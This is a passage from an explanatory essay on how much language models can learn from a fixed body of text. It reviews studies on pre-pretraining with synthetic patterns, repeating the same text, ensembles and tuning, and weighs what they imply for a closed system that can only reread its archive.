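A closed system can also generate unlimited data unrelated to its archive. Some earlier studies found that language models learn faster if they are first trained on artificial patterns, such as matching brackets or cellular automata. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models with up to 881 million parameters. When total computation was fixed, training on patterns first never lowered the loss on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating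 the text was a better use of the computation.

In a second test, they added the practice on top of the normal training instead of replacing part of it. This lowered the loss for models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. This test is closer to the situation of a closed system with idle processors. Such a system could also use the extra computing to train an ensemble, but they did not compare the two.

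Stern and colleagues reproduced an earlier result, finding that practice on cellular automata improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent. When they changed the scale of some of the network's random starting values, the model without practice improved by 9 per cent and the advantage of practice disappeared. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that models that fill in hidden words seemed much better than standard language models at learning from repeated text until both had strong weight decay. A gain in data efficiency may therefore partly reflect poor tuning of the standard method used for comparison.

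### Applying the results to a closed system

These experiments show that standard training leaves much of the information in a text unused, but not how much the best current method leaves unused. On Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens, the estimated lower limit on loss fell from 3.43 nats for single models to 3.17 for ensembles of large models. Both limits depend on the method, and a better method could have a lower one. The text itself must also set a limit, since fixed evidence cannot settle every question, but nobody has measured it.

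People may learn language from about 50 to 100 million tokens, according to research cited by Stern and colleagues. This suggests that models could learn much more from this amount of text, although people also learn from sight, touch and conversation. q0's largest ensemble, trained on 100 million tokens, answered only 49 per cent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

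Most of the experiments used between 50 million and a few billion tokens, far fewer than the largest current models are trained on. In Qin and colleagues' formula, R* falls by about 60 per cent with each tenfold increase in text if model size is fixed. Kim and colleagues expect their gain to persist, but they studied ensembles as well as repetition, so their expectation and the formula could both be right. A closed civilisation with a vast archive might gain much less from rereading it than these small models gained from repetition.

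Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do, because every token counts equally, including punctuation and names that nobody could guess. Models with lower loss did generally do better on tests. The best ensemble of Kim and colleagues scored 9 per cent higher on three simple tests than their best standard model. In another experiment, they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one copy trained on 73 billion. Part of that gain came from better settings, since the copy trained on more text used the original ones. None of these tests measured whether a model could discover anything new.

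Researchers developed ensembles, weight decay and distillation over decades of work with many other datasets, so these methods drew on knowledge from outside the fixed text. A closed system can use the methods it already knows, but it has to find new ones itself. In Prime Intellect's tests on a related training contest, AI agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving.

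Slowrun's entrants also get a little information from outside the training text each time they test a method on the held-out text. Samip Dahal, one of the organisers, acknowledged this on Hacker News but called the amount tiny. Choosing the best of 1,000 methods conveys at most log₂ 1,000 (about 10) bits about the held-out text. A closed system could run the same kind of test by setting aside part of its archive, as q0 does to weight its models.
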